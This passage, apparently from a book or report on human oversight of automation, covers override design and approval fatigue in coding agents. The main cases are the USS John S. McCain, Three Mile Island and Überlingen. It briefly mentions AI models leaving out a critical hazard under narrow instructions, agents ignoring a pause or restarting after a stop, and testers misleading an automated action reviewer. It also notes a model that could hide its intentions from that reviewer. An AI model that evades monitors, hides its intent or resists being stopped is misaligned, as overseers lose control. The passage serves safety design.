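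More capable models did not always do better. In a smaller test with 24 of the descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, though many of its answers were empty, leaving only nine usable pairs for the detailed work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 per cent, and in 96 per cent even when the instructions forbade safety caveats. The difference may come from how companies train their models, but the study did not test this.

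Shin also tried a remedy in which a second model checked the original description for anything critical that the first model's narrow report had left out. It recovered all the omitted findings in 24 cases, and raised three false alerts on 24 matched cases without a second hazard. At that rate, if 1,000 reports a day included ten with an omitted hazard, staff would get about 134 alerts, of which ten would be real. Checking that many alerts may be worthwhile for collapsed lungs, but the hospital would need someone with time to do it.

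The study has a single author, uses artificial cases, and relies on two AI models to judge the answers, although the judges agreed closely. Several of the models were already old when Shin tested them in June 2026. The exact percentages should not guide a purchase, but a buyer can easily repeat the test by giving a system the same input with a narrow and an open instruction and counting what disappears under the narrow one. The interface should list what the system checked for, so that nobody mistakes a missing warning for an all-clear.

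### Whether confidence scores and explanations help

Experiments so far have found only limited evidence that explaining how an AI reached its answer helps people catch its mistakes. Designers often hope that showing people these explanations, or how confident the AI is, will help.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, some with advice from an AI model. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the advice. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73 per cent on their own and about 11 percentage points lower with the biased advice. Adding an image that highlighted the areas the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this drop, even when the highlighted areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis. The clinicians worked through an online survey, so they had less information, and less at stake, than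 they would with a real patient.

In a 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on language models' answers, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Sources probably help because people can check them, while a fluent explanation usually gives people nothing new to check.

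Telling operators how confident the automation is can help if the information is accurate and they can understand it. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read language models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving the answers. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

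A designer who wants to use a confidence score should therefore first check that it matches how often the model is right, including on unusual cases. For example, about 90 per cent of the answers marked 90 per cent should be right. The designer should then test the display with people like the real operators, mix in some wrong answers, and count how many of those they catch and how many right answers they reject. Asking operators whether they like the display is not enough, because they may like one that improves neither count. Even an accurate score covers only what the model has reported. A score of 98 per cent for a nodule can be accurate even when the model has failed to report the collapsed lung next to it.

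## Building the override and setting its limits

An operator who has noticed a problem still needs a way to stop or correct the automation. A working override meets seven requirements.

| Requirement | What tends to happen without it |
|---|---|
| The operator can reach it in time | The person who sees the danger has to run, log in or phone someone |
| It works when the automation is broken | The fault that calls for the override also disables it |
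| It acts at once | Harm continues, and the operator may think the override has failed and try something worse |
| The automation does not switch itself back on | The operator has to correct the same error again and again, as the pilots did with MCAS |
| It can be partial | The operator loses healthy functions along with the faulty one, or puts off using the override in order to keep them |
| It leaves the process in a state a person can manage | The operator gets control in a worse position than before |
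| Everyone can see who has control | Two people work against each other, or each waits for the other |

The override should share no power supply, network or software with the automation, so that it still works when the automation fails. Suppose a warehouse's sorting machines fail ten times a year, and two of those failures are caused by the network that also carries the stop button's signal. The button will then fail twice a year when someone needs it, even if the button itself never breaks. Because the fault is in the network, the solution is to run a separate wire for the signal rather than buy a better button.

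### USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The crew thought they had lost steering, but it worked throughout, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019).

Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that at 5:19 a.m. the captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and set the speed at the same time. He ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take the throttles at another console. While transferring throttle control, the sailors accidentally transferred steering too. They also unlinked the throttles, so each controlled only one propeller.

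The helmsman had been holding a little right rudder against the current. Without it, the ship began to turn left. The captain ordered the ship to slow down, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, which made the ship turn faster. About three minutes later, a sailor at the backup steering station in the stern took control. The sailor didn't know the station was already set to 33 degrees left rudder, and the rudder swung hard left. The ships collided five minutes after the captain's first order.

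The console had an emergency button that would have returned steering to the helmsman. Pressing it would probably have prevented the collision, according to the NTSB findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*. Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* explains that the helmsman didn't press it because he thought it would send the steering to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped that step of the emergency procedure because she believed the system was already in manual mode. A label such as "Steer from here" might have helped them more than "emergency override to manual".

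It was also hard to tell who had control. ProPublica journalists built a replica of the consoles, and *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* describes how easily a sailor could miss which station had the steering or whether the throttles were linked.

In the system's normal, computer-assisted mode, two people at different stations had to act before the steering moved from one to the other, which guarded against accidental transfers. But the ship was in backup manual mode, in which any station could take the steering by itself. The captain told investigators that this mode gave "more direct" communication with the steering and that captains of similar ships had told him they liked it too, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019). gCaptain reports that he had also grown to distrust the computer system, which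 had produced a stream of mostly false steering alarms. The false alarms therefore probably deprived the ship of a safeguard as well as wasting the crew's time.

Better controls would have solved only part of the problem. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and the lee helmsman was on loan from a ship with a different console. The 14 people on watch had averaged about five hours of sleep in the previous day. The NTSB named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause and found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely.

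The Navy then surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the Navy planned to fit physical throttles to every destroyer with this system, starting in summer 2020. The throttles supplement the touch screens rather than replace them, according to Task & Purpose. The work has been slow. In May 2023, the Navy was training sailors from USS Fitzgerald on equipment that their ship would not get until the following year (Sullivan, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*, 2023).

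Physical throttles address one of the errors well, because a sailor can see and feel when two levers are in different positions. They do not stop one station from taking control of the steering from another. To address that, the NTSB recommended that these destroyers use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, and that the Navy write down the transfer procedure and test sailors on it.

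Crews also need to know when to give up on the normal controls. In August 2023, the cargo ship BBC Africa was passing steering from one bridge station to another in the Houston Ship Channel when its rudder swung hard left, probably because of a failed switch. The chief officer tried several times to regain normal steering. The master activated the emergency override after about a minute, too late to avoid a collision, according to gCaptain's *Micro Switch Failure Caused $1.1 Million Houston Ship Channel Collision, NTSB Finds*. In a narrow channel, the crew should probably try the override first and look for the cause later.

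### Emergency stops in machinery

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts immediately. Category 1 uses the power to brake the machine, then cuts the power. Category 2 stops the machine and leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Releasing the stop button must not restart the machine, and restarting should require a separate action.

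Cutting the power at once is often not the safest choice. A heavy grinding wheel may spin for a minute without power but stop within seconds if the motor brakes it. A robot that holds a steel plate with an electromagnet will drop it if it loses power. In some chemical reactors, heat builds up dangerously when the stirrer stops.

Braking under power relies on the motor's controller, which may be the part that has failed. To stop the machine even if the controller does nothing, a designer can add a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds, whether or not the machine has stopped, and a spring-loaded brake that closes when the power goes off.

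Sometimes a person wants to stop a machine that is not endangering anyone. For example, a supervisor might withdraw a robot's permission to continue a job while it is carrying a tray of hot liquid. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, and recommends that engineers agree beforehand on how the machine should end each action. The robot might put the tray down and then stop, while the emergency button would still halt it immediately if someone stepped in front of it. Gill-Lakhowal would test the plan by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with what the engineers approved. The engineers should also measure how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

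### Stopping a software agent

The same requirements apply to an AI agent working on a company's computers. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new billing system and emailing each customer. After 4,000 accounts, an employee notices that the prices are wrong. The employee may need to do four different things:

- **Pause.** The agent starts no new steps but keeps its records, so that people can see what it was doing.
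- **Cancel pending actions.** A pause does not stop emails already waiting in a queue, jobs scheduled for the night, or other agents that this one has started.
- **Revoke access.** The company withdraws the passwords and keys that let the agent change accounts or send emails.
- **Undo.** Staff restore the 4,000 accounts from a saved copy or reverse the changes one by one.

The employee should usually pause the agent first, because revoking its access halfway through moving an account may leave the customer in both billing systems or in neither. If the agent ignores the pause, or is doing damage quickly, the employee should revoke its access first and deal with the half-moved account later. The developers can make revoking access much safer by having the system either complete each account's move or leave the account untouched.

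A message telling the agent to stop is a weak override because it depends on the agent reading and obeying it. The pause and the access controls should run outside the agent, for example in a separate service that every request must pass through. The agent must not have permission to change that service or to issue itself new keys.

Revoking access also has to take effect at once. Some access keys keep working until they expire, even after an administrator closes the account. If the agent changes 20 accounts a minute and its key lasts another hour, it can damage 1,200 more accounts after the employee thinks they have stopped it. Many companies also run software that restarts any program that stops unexpectedly, which could bring the agent back within seconds. A good stop control therefore blocks restarts. It also displays who paused the agent and why, where everyone can see it, so that a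 colleague on the next shift does not switch it back on.

A partial override might stop the agent from sending emails and changing accounts but let it keep reading both, which could help staff find the error. Undoing is the least dependable of the four actions. Staff can restore an account but cannot unsend an email, and a customer may already have paid the wrong price. Anything the agent does that staff cannot undo therefore needs more protection beforehand. The EU's AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure in high-risk systems, but a button that only pauses the agent would not perform the other three actions.

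### Airbus and Boeing on who has the last word

An override can also do harm, so designers must decide how much authority to give the person using it. Airliner manufacturers have argued about this for decades. On modern airliners, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore block a command that would take the aircraft outside its *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely.

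Airbus uses *hard limits*. With the computers working normally, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets only the steepest climb the system allows. Boeing uses *soft limits* on its computer-controlled aircraft, such as the 777 and 787. Near the limit, the controls become harder to move and warnings sound, but in an emergency the pilot can exceed it by using more force, as Airways' *Airbus Flight Laws* explains.

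In *Safety Innovation 7 Flight Envelope Protection* (2023), Airbus argues that its system gives pilots the aircraft's best performance while reducing the risk of losing control or overstressing the aircraft. Loss of control has long been a leading cause of accidents. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull back fully without judging where the limit is.

The case for soft limits is that the pilot may need more than the computer allows. The usual structural limit for an airliner is 2.5 g, or two and a half times normal gravity, but an aircraft can often survive more. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Bubble of Protection* (1999) quotes Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at a pilots' union, as saying that hitting the ground damages an aircraft's structure more than excessive force does. The article cites the pilots of the Boeing 747SP whose autopilot could correct no further over the Pacific.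 They pulled well over 2.5 g to save the aircraft.

How much this matters depends on speed. The greatest force a wing can produce before it stalls is roughly

maximum g = (speed ÷ stall speed in level flight)².

A pilot flying at 1.3 times the stall speed, which is typical just before landing, can reach only about 1.7 g. Below about 1.6 times the stall speed, the wing stalls before the aircraft reaches 2.5 g, so removing the structural limit would not help the pilot. Rogers' argument is strongest for a fast aircraft in a dive. An advocate of hard limits could reply that a limit on how far the aircraft can roll might have kept the 747 out of its dive.

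Hard limits do the most harm when the computer is wrong about where the limit is. In 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 after it took off from Bilbao. The aircraft was nowhere near a stall, but its stall protection pitched the nose down, and it lost about 4,000 feet. The crew eventually disabled the protection by switching off part of the equipment that supplied the readings. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* notes that Airbus does not give pilots a dedicated control for removing the limits.

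Pilots can also make serious errors. On Atlas Air flight 3591 in 2019, the crew of a Boeing 767 accidentally activated the mode for abandoning a landing. The first officer became disoriented and pushed the nose down while the autopilot was trying to climb. The aircraft hit the water at more than 430 knots, 32 seconds after the mode came on, according to AIN's *NTSB Cites First Officer Actions in Atlas Crash* (2020). Hard limits on speed and nose-down pitch are meant for errors like this, though nobody can say whether they would have saved this flight.

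The two philosophies are also closer than people often suggest. An airline pilot quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* (2013) points out that all jets warn or resist the pilot near the limits, and that Airbus has slightly more of these systems, set to act slightly earlier. SKYbrary's *SE040* describes an industry programme to prevent loss of control, under which manufacturers are asked to provide protection with either hard or soft limits. It seems reasonable to use a hard limit against stalling, since pulling further never helps, and a soft one for structural loads, where the aircraft has a margin that might save it. With either kind, the crew needs to know, and have practised, how to switch off a protection that is acting on bad readings.

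### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. The level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the tank. No instrument measured the water over the core. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely with water, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered and severely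 damaged.

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. It also criticised their training, the procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident.

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977. They avoided serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers had written warnings about this kind of event, but nobody passed clear instructions on to other plants. A Davis-Besse shift supervisor argues in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the Three Mile Island crew did what they were trained to do. The commission's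 findings largely support this. It would therefore be unfair to blame the accident on reckless operators, and a stricter rule against overrides would have left the misleading light in place.

A week after the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) required operators at plants of this type to leave the emergency pumps running for at least 20 minutes. After that, they could stop the pumps only if the water was at least 50 degrees below its boiling point at the current pressure, or if two other pumps had taken over and were cooling steadily. If they stopped the pumps and could not keep the 50-degree margin, they had to restart them. They also had to check the pressure and other readings, not just the level in the pressuriser.

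The temperature condition is more useful than the delay. At Three Mile Island, the operators switched off the first pump after about four and a half minutes. A 20-minute rule alone would only have postponed the mistake. The water was still at its boiling point after 20 minutes, so the temperature condition would have required the operators to keep the pumps on.

### The collision over Überlingen

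On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying towards the same point over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. An air traffic controller in Zurich was working two stations alone while a colleague rested. He noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the planes collided, told the Tupolev to descend.

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which coordinates its instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Seven seconds after the controller began speaking, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the climb instruction to his colleagues, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. The Tupolev kept descending, as did the Boeing, whose pilots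 were following TCAS, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. The Boeing's pilots reported their descent 23 seconds after the system's instruction, but he did not hear the report. A controller in Karlsruhe had seen the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but the main telephone system was off for maintenance and the backup had a fault.

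Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, describe all this in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). They also found that the Tupolev's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012) notes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that the United States already told pilots to follow TCAS over a controller. Eighteen months before the collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had nearly collided in very similar circumstances.

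A crew that overrides its TCAS also undermines the other aircraft's avoidance manoeuvre, because each crew's instruction works only if the other crew follows its own. The BFU therefore recommended that pilots follow TCAS instructions even if a controller contradicts them, unless doing so would be too dangerous, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. It also wanted TCAS to send its instructions to controllers automatically.

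A clear rule does not guarantee that people will follow it. In 2013, Swiss investigators reported on an incident in which a crew initially followed TCAS but then obeyed the controller. The two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### Ways to limit a harmful override

| Limit | How it helps when the person is wrong | What it costs when the automation is wrong |
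|---|---|---|
| Delay | The person has time to notice more evidence | The automation goes on doing harm until the delay ends |
| Second person | Someone else may catch the mistake | The second person takes time, may be absent or may make the same mistake |
| Bounded authority | A wrong correction can do only limited damage | The right correction may lie outside the bounds |
| Protection that nobody can disable | The mistaken override cannot happen | People have no remedy for a bad sensor or a bad rule |

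A delay before operators can override automation suits a process in which the automatic action does little harm for a while. At a nuclear plant, 20 minutes of unnecessary cooling water is a nuisance. The crew of the Lion Air flight that crashed fought MCAS for only about six minutes, so a 20-minute delay would have left them with no override.

A second person helps most if they have different information. The supervisors at the Marshall pipeline did not, and they misread the same alarms as the operators. The two-person transfer on USS John S. McCain was useful because it made the people at both stations aware of a change. Requiring two people would be a poor safeguard for an emergency stop, which one person must be able to use alone.

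With bounded authority, operators at a plant might be able to reduce the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to 600 but not to 100. Engineers would have to show that 600 gallons a minute is enough to protect the core and would not do serious damage if the pumps had started for no reason.

The choice depends mostly on which mistake is worse. A free override does less harm than no override if

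share of overrides that are wrong × harm from a wrong override < share that are right × harm from leaving the automation running.

Suppose operators want to stop the emergency pumps 100 times and are right 99 times. Letting the pumps run unnecessarily costs $1 million each time, and stopping them wrongly costs $1 billion. (The Kemeny Commission put the cost of Three Mile Island at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion.) An unrestricted override would then cost $1 billion in total, compared with $99 million if nobody could stop the pumps. The override would save money only if operators were wrong less than about once in 1,000 times.

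Switching MCAS off by mistake would only have made the aircraft handle somewhat worse in a rare situation, so its override should have been as quick and easy as possible. It should also have let the pilots keep using electric trim.

When either mistake could be fatal, the designer can do more by improving the evidence than by adjusting the limit. Pilots should be able to override a protection that relies on one sensor. A protection that compares several sensors of different kinds can oppose the pilot's inputs while the sensors agree, and allow them, with a clear warning, when the sensors disagree. This can still fail if the sensors agree on a wrong value, as the two frozen ones did on the A321, so the crew needs a last resort that works without them.

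## Asking people to approve the actions of AI agents

An override stops automation that is already acting. Many AI agents also have an earlier check, in which the agent proposes an action, such as running a command or making a payment, and waits for its user to allow or refuse it. This check only helps if the user notices the bad requests.

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, for a long time, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. OpenAI's Codex works in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. It needs permission for anything else, such as reaching the internet. The user can allow an action once or allow that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

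Users can also write *allow rules*, which permit certain commands in advance, but it is easy to make these too broad. A rule that permits every command starting with "python" lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule by June 2026, and that rules this broad were common. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI describe a coworker's settings file that always let Codex start a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

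### Why people stop reading the requests

*Approval fatigue* means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. One cause is that the same person both uses the agent and oversees it. A developer wants to finish a task, and every request delays it, whereas a control-room operator's job is to supervise. One developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that approvals defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

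Agents also work faster than people can read. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent that operated websites often missed what it did because the screen changed too quickly. Since nearly every approval request is harmless, careful reading almost never finds a problem, as with alarms that are usually false.

Many requests also don't show what the action will do. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect. People write such reports only after something goes wrong, so the numbers don't measure how often approval fails.

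### What people approve and what they catch

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic. That doesn't prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent if only one request in 1,000 were harmful. A designer needs to know what share of harmful requests people refuse.

Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous requests from an AI agent, using 1,053 paid testers in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

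The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than on a real project. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated check. The drop during the session is harder to attribute to the low stakes, which were the same throughout.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these. But they had only 18 requests to read, all in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. A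 developer who reviews hundreds of technical requests, almost none of them bad, has a much harder task.

People also miss faults in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code which still passed the visible checks. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 faults. In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are will often fail to reveal a missed fault.

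A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught half of the hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small. Programming skill helped, as beginners caught 17 per cent of hidden faults and advanced programmers caught 57 per cent. Experience with agents made no clear difference.

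Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic suggests that users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical details or corrections, so the interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users would stop a dangerous command.

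Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had proposed to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the changes in their earliest reviews and 42.4 per cent in their latest, and their comments per review fell by 22 per cent. The agents may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of code quality. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better, because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

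Warning people about the risks is unlikely to be enough. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Careful code reviewers were only slightly less likely than other developers to approve actions this way (61 against 67 per cent). A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code they review.

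### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that using agents not only tires people but also wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that oversight requires. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, tired users will reward plans that are easy to skim, and the agent will learn to produce more of them.

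This position paper reports no new measurements and draws on research into automation, interviews, users' own accounts and studies of other uses of AI. The experiment with paid testers supports the claim about attention, but a night's sleep might reverse that kind of decline. The experiment does not show a lasting loss of ability, which would require following people for months. The feedback loop is a reasonable worry for anyone who trains models on approvals, but the paper does not demonstrate it in a real system.

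Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose many remedies. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and separate the reviewer from whoever benefits from an approval. They could also plant known errors, called *canaries*, and give a break or retraining to reviewers who miss them. Rotation and canaries seem especially promising because they do not rely on reviewers noticing that they are tired. The paper acknowledges that tracking reviewers this closely is a form of workplace surveillance.

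The paper answers three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents change faster than people can adjust.
- **Better tools and explanations will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but say that explanations need the same attention that is running out, and that no interface can fix a badly organised job.
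- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people could make matters worse.

The second reply is the weakest. It is a convincing argument against tools that give people more to read, but much less so against tools that reduce the decisions they have to make.

### Choosing what to ask about

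Approval is only one way to supervise an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. Besides approving actions, the developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Designers can use these other methods so that people are asked to approve only the actions that need it.

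Take the agent from the previous section, which moves 10,000 customer accounts to a new billing system and emails each customer.

1. **Rank actions by how hard they are to undo and how much harm they could do.** The ranking should follow the effect and the destination, since the same command can send code to a private store or a public one. Software can help with the sorting but makes mistakes. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, a model that classified tools from their descriptions let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked.
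2. **Allow cheap, reversible actions without asking.** The agent can draft emails and change a test copy of the accounts freely. Reading needs more care than it seems to, because an agent that has read a password may later send it somewhere.
3. **Review the plan before the steps.** People seem to take plans more seriously, since Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of them. Wu and colleagues found that developers most often intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task, which a plan can reveal early. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. A plan to "move all accounts" would look fine even if the new prices were wrong.
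4. **Batch related actions.** The agent could move 20 accounts and show the old and new prices side by side before it continues. In an experiment by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks partway through a task cut the total time by 13.5 per cent compared with a single check at the end, because an early error had less chance to spoil later steps.
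5. **Sample the rest.** Someone should regularly look through actions that ran without approval to find out whether the ranking is right.
6. **Make irreversible actions slow.** The company could hold the emails for an hour after a person approves them, and require a second person for large refunds. The request must come before the action, because asking afterwards only notifies the user.

Designers can also make permanent actions safer by giving people a way to reverse them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins for this.

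Each remaining request should describe the effect in plain words, including whether anyone can undo it, for example "Email 4,000 customers their new price. The emails cannot be recalled." Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. An "always allow" button that appears after the tenth click could therefore give permanent approval to actions that people accepted only because they were tired.

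### An example with 200 requests a day

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. Over 250 working days, it makes 50,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. If the user spends about 17 minutes a day on approvals, they have about 5 seconds for each request. If the system asks about only ten requests a day, they have about 100 seconds for each.

The table assumes that those ten include 80 per cent of the harmful requests. The 14 per cent catch rate comes from Anthropic's experiment. The 50 per cent figure is a guess that falls between the results of Dissanayake and colleagues and those of Yan.

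| | Ask about all 200 | Ask about 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the user sees in a year | 50 | 40 |
| Share the user catches | 14% | 50% |
| Harmful requests caught | 7 | 20 |
| Harmful requests approved by mistake | 43 | 20 |
| Harmful actions that run without a request | 0 | 10 |

The selective system catches nearly three times as many harmful requests in the same time. If the ranking is right and the company keeps backups, the ten harmful actions that run without a request for approval are also the easiest to repair.

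The benefit depends on people using the extra time. If they click through ten requests as carelessly as 200, they catch 14 per cent of 40, or between five and six, which is slightly fewer than before. To match the earlier result, they have to catch 17.5 per cent.

Giving people fewer approval requests may not improve their decisions. In Yan's experiment, one group of participants wrote rules in advance to allow, refuse or ask about four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They received 11 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who reviewed each action individually. However, they approved 67 per cent of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. The groups were not fully randomised, so the rules may not have caused the whole difference.

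Even among the ten daily requests, only about one in 60 is harmful. The company could add a canary, which is a fake dangerous-looking request that does nothing if the user approves it. One canary a week would more than double the number of dangerous-looking requests the user sees. It would also let the company measure its own catch rate and use that in place of the guess in the table.

Random sampling does little to catch rare harm. If someone checks five of the 190 actions that run without approval each day, and ten of those actions a year are harmful, they will find a harmful one about once every four years. Sampling is better at revealing common mistakes in the ranking, such as a whole type of action placed in the wrong group. It makes sense to sample new tools and unfamiliar destinations more heavily.

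Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed 39.2 per cent human review and the other 29.6 per cent.

### Letting software review the requests

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. A separate classifier checks each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers, and it did no worse late in a session than early.

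The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. At its 89.0 per cent rate, the classifier alone would block about 45 of the 50 harmful requests in the 200-request example, more than twice as many as selective prompting.

OpenAI uses a separate agent to review requests that would take Codex outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user faced three requests instead of 720. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer does not widen Codex's permissions.

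Automated reviewers still make mistakes. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, such as by weakening security settings. It also refused about 0.9 per cent of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would refuse up to 450 harmless requests a year in the example. That would be tolerable if the agent could usually find another way, but a serious nuisance if every refusal stopped the work.

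More seriously, someone could mislead the reviewer, as OpenAI's own testers did. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look innocent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Bainbridge's argument implies that automated review leaves people with even less practice. A user who sees three requests in 10,000 actions will know little about what the agent has been doing, and those three may be the hardest to judge. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to start judging requests from an agent that has repeatedly tried actions the classifier flagged as dangerous.

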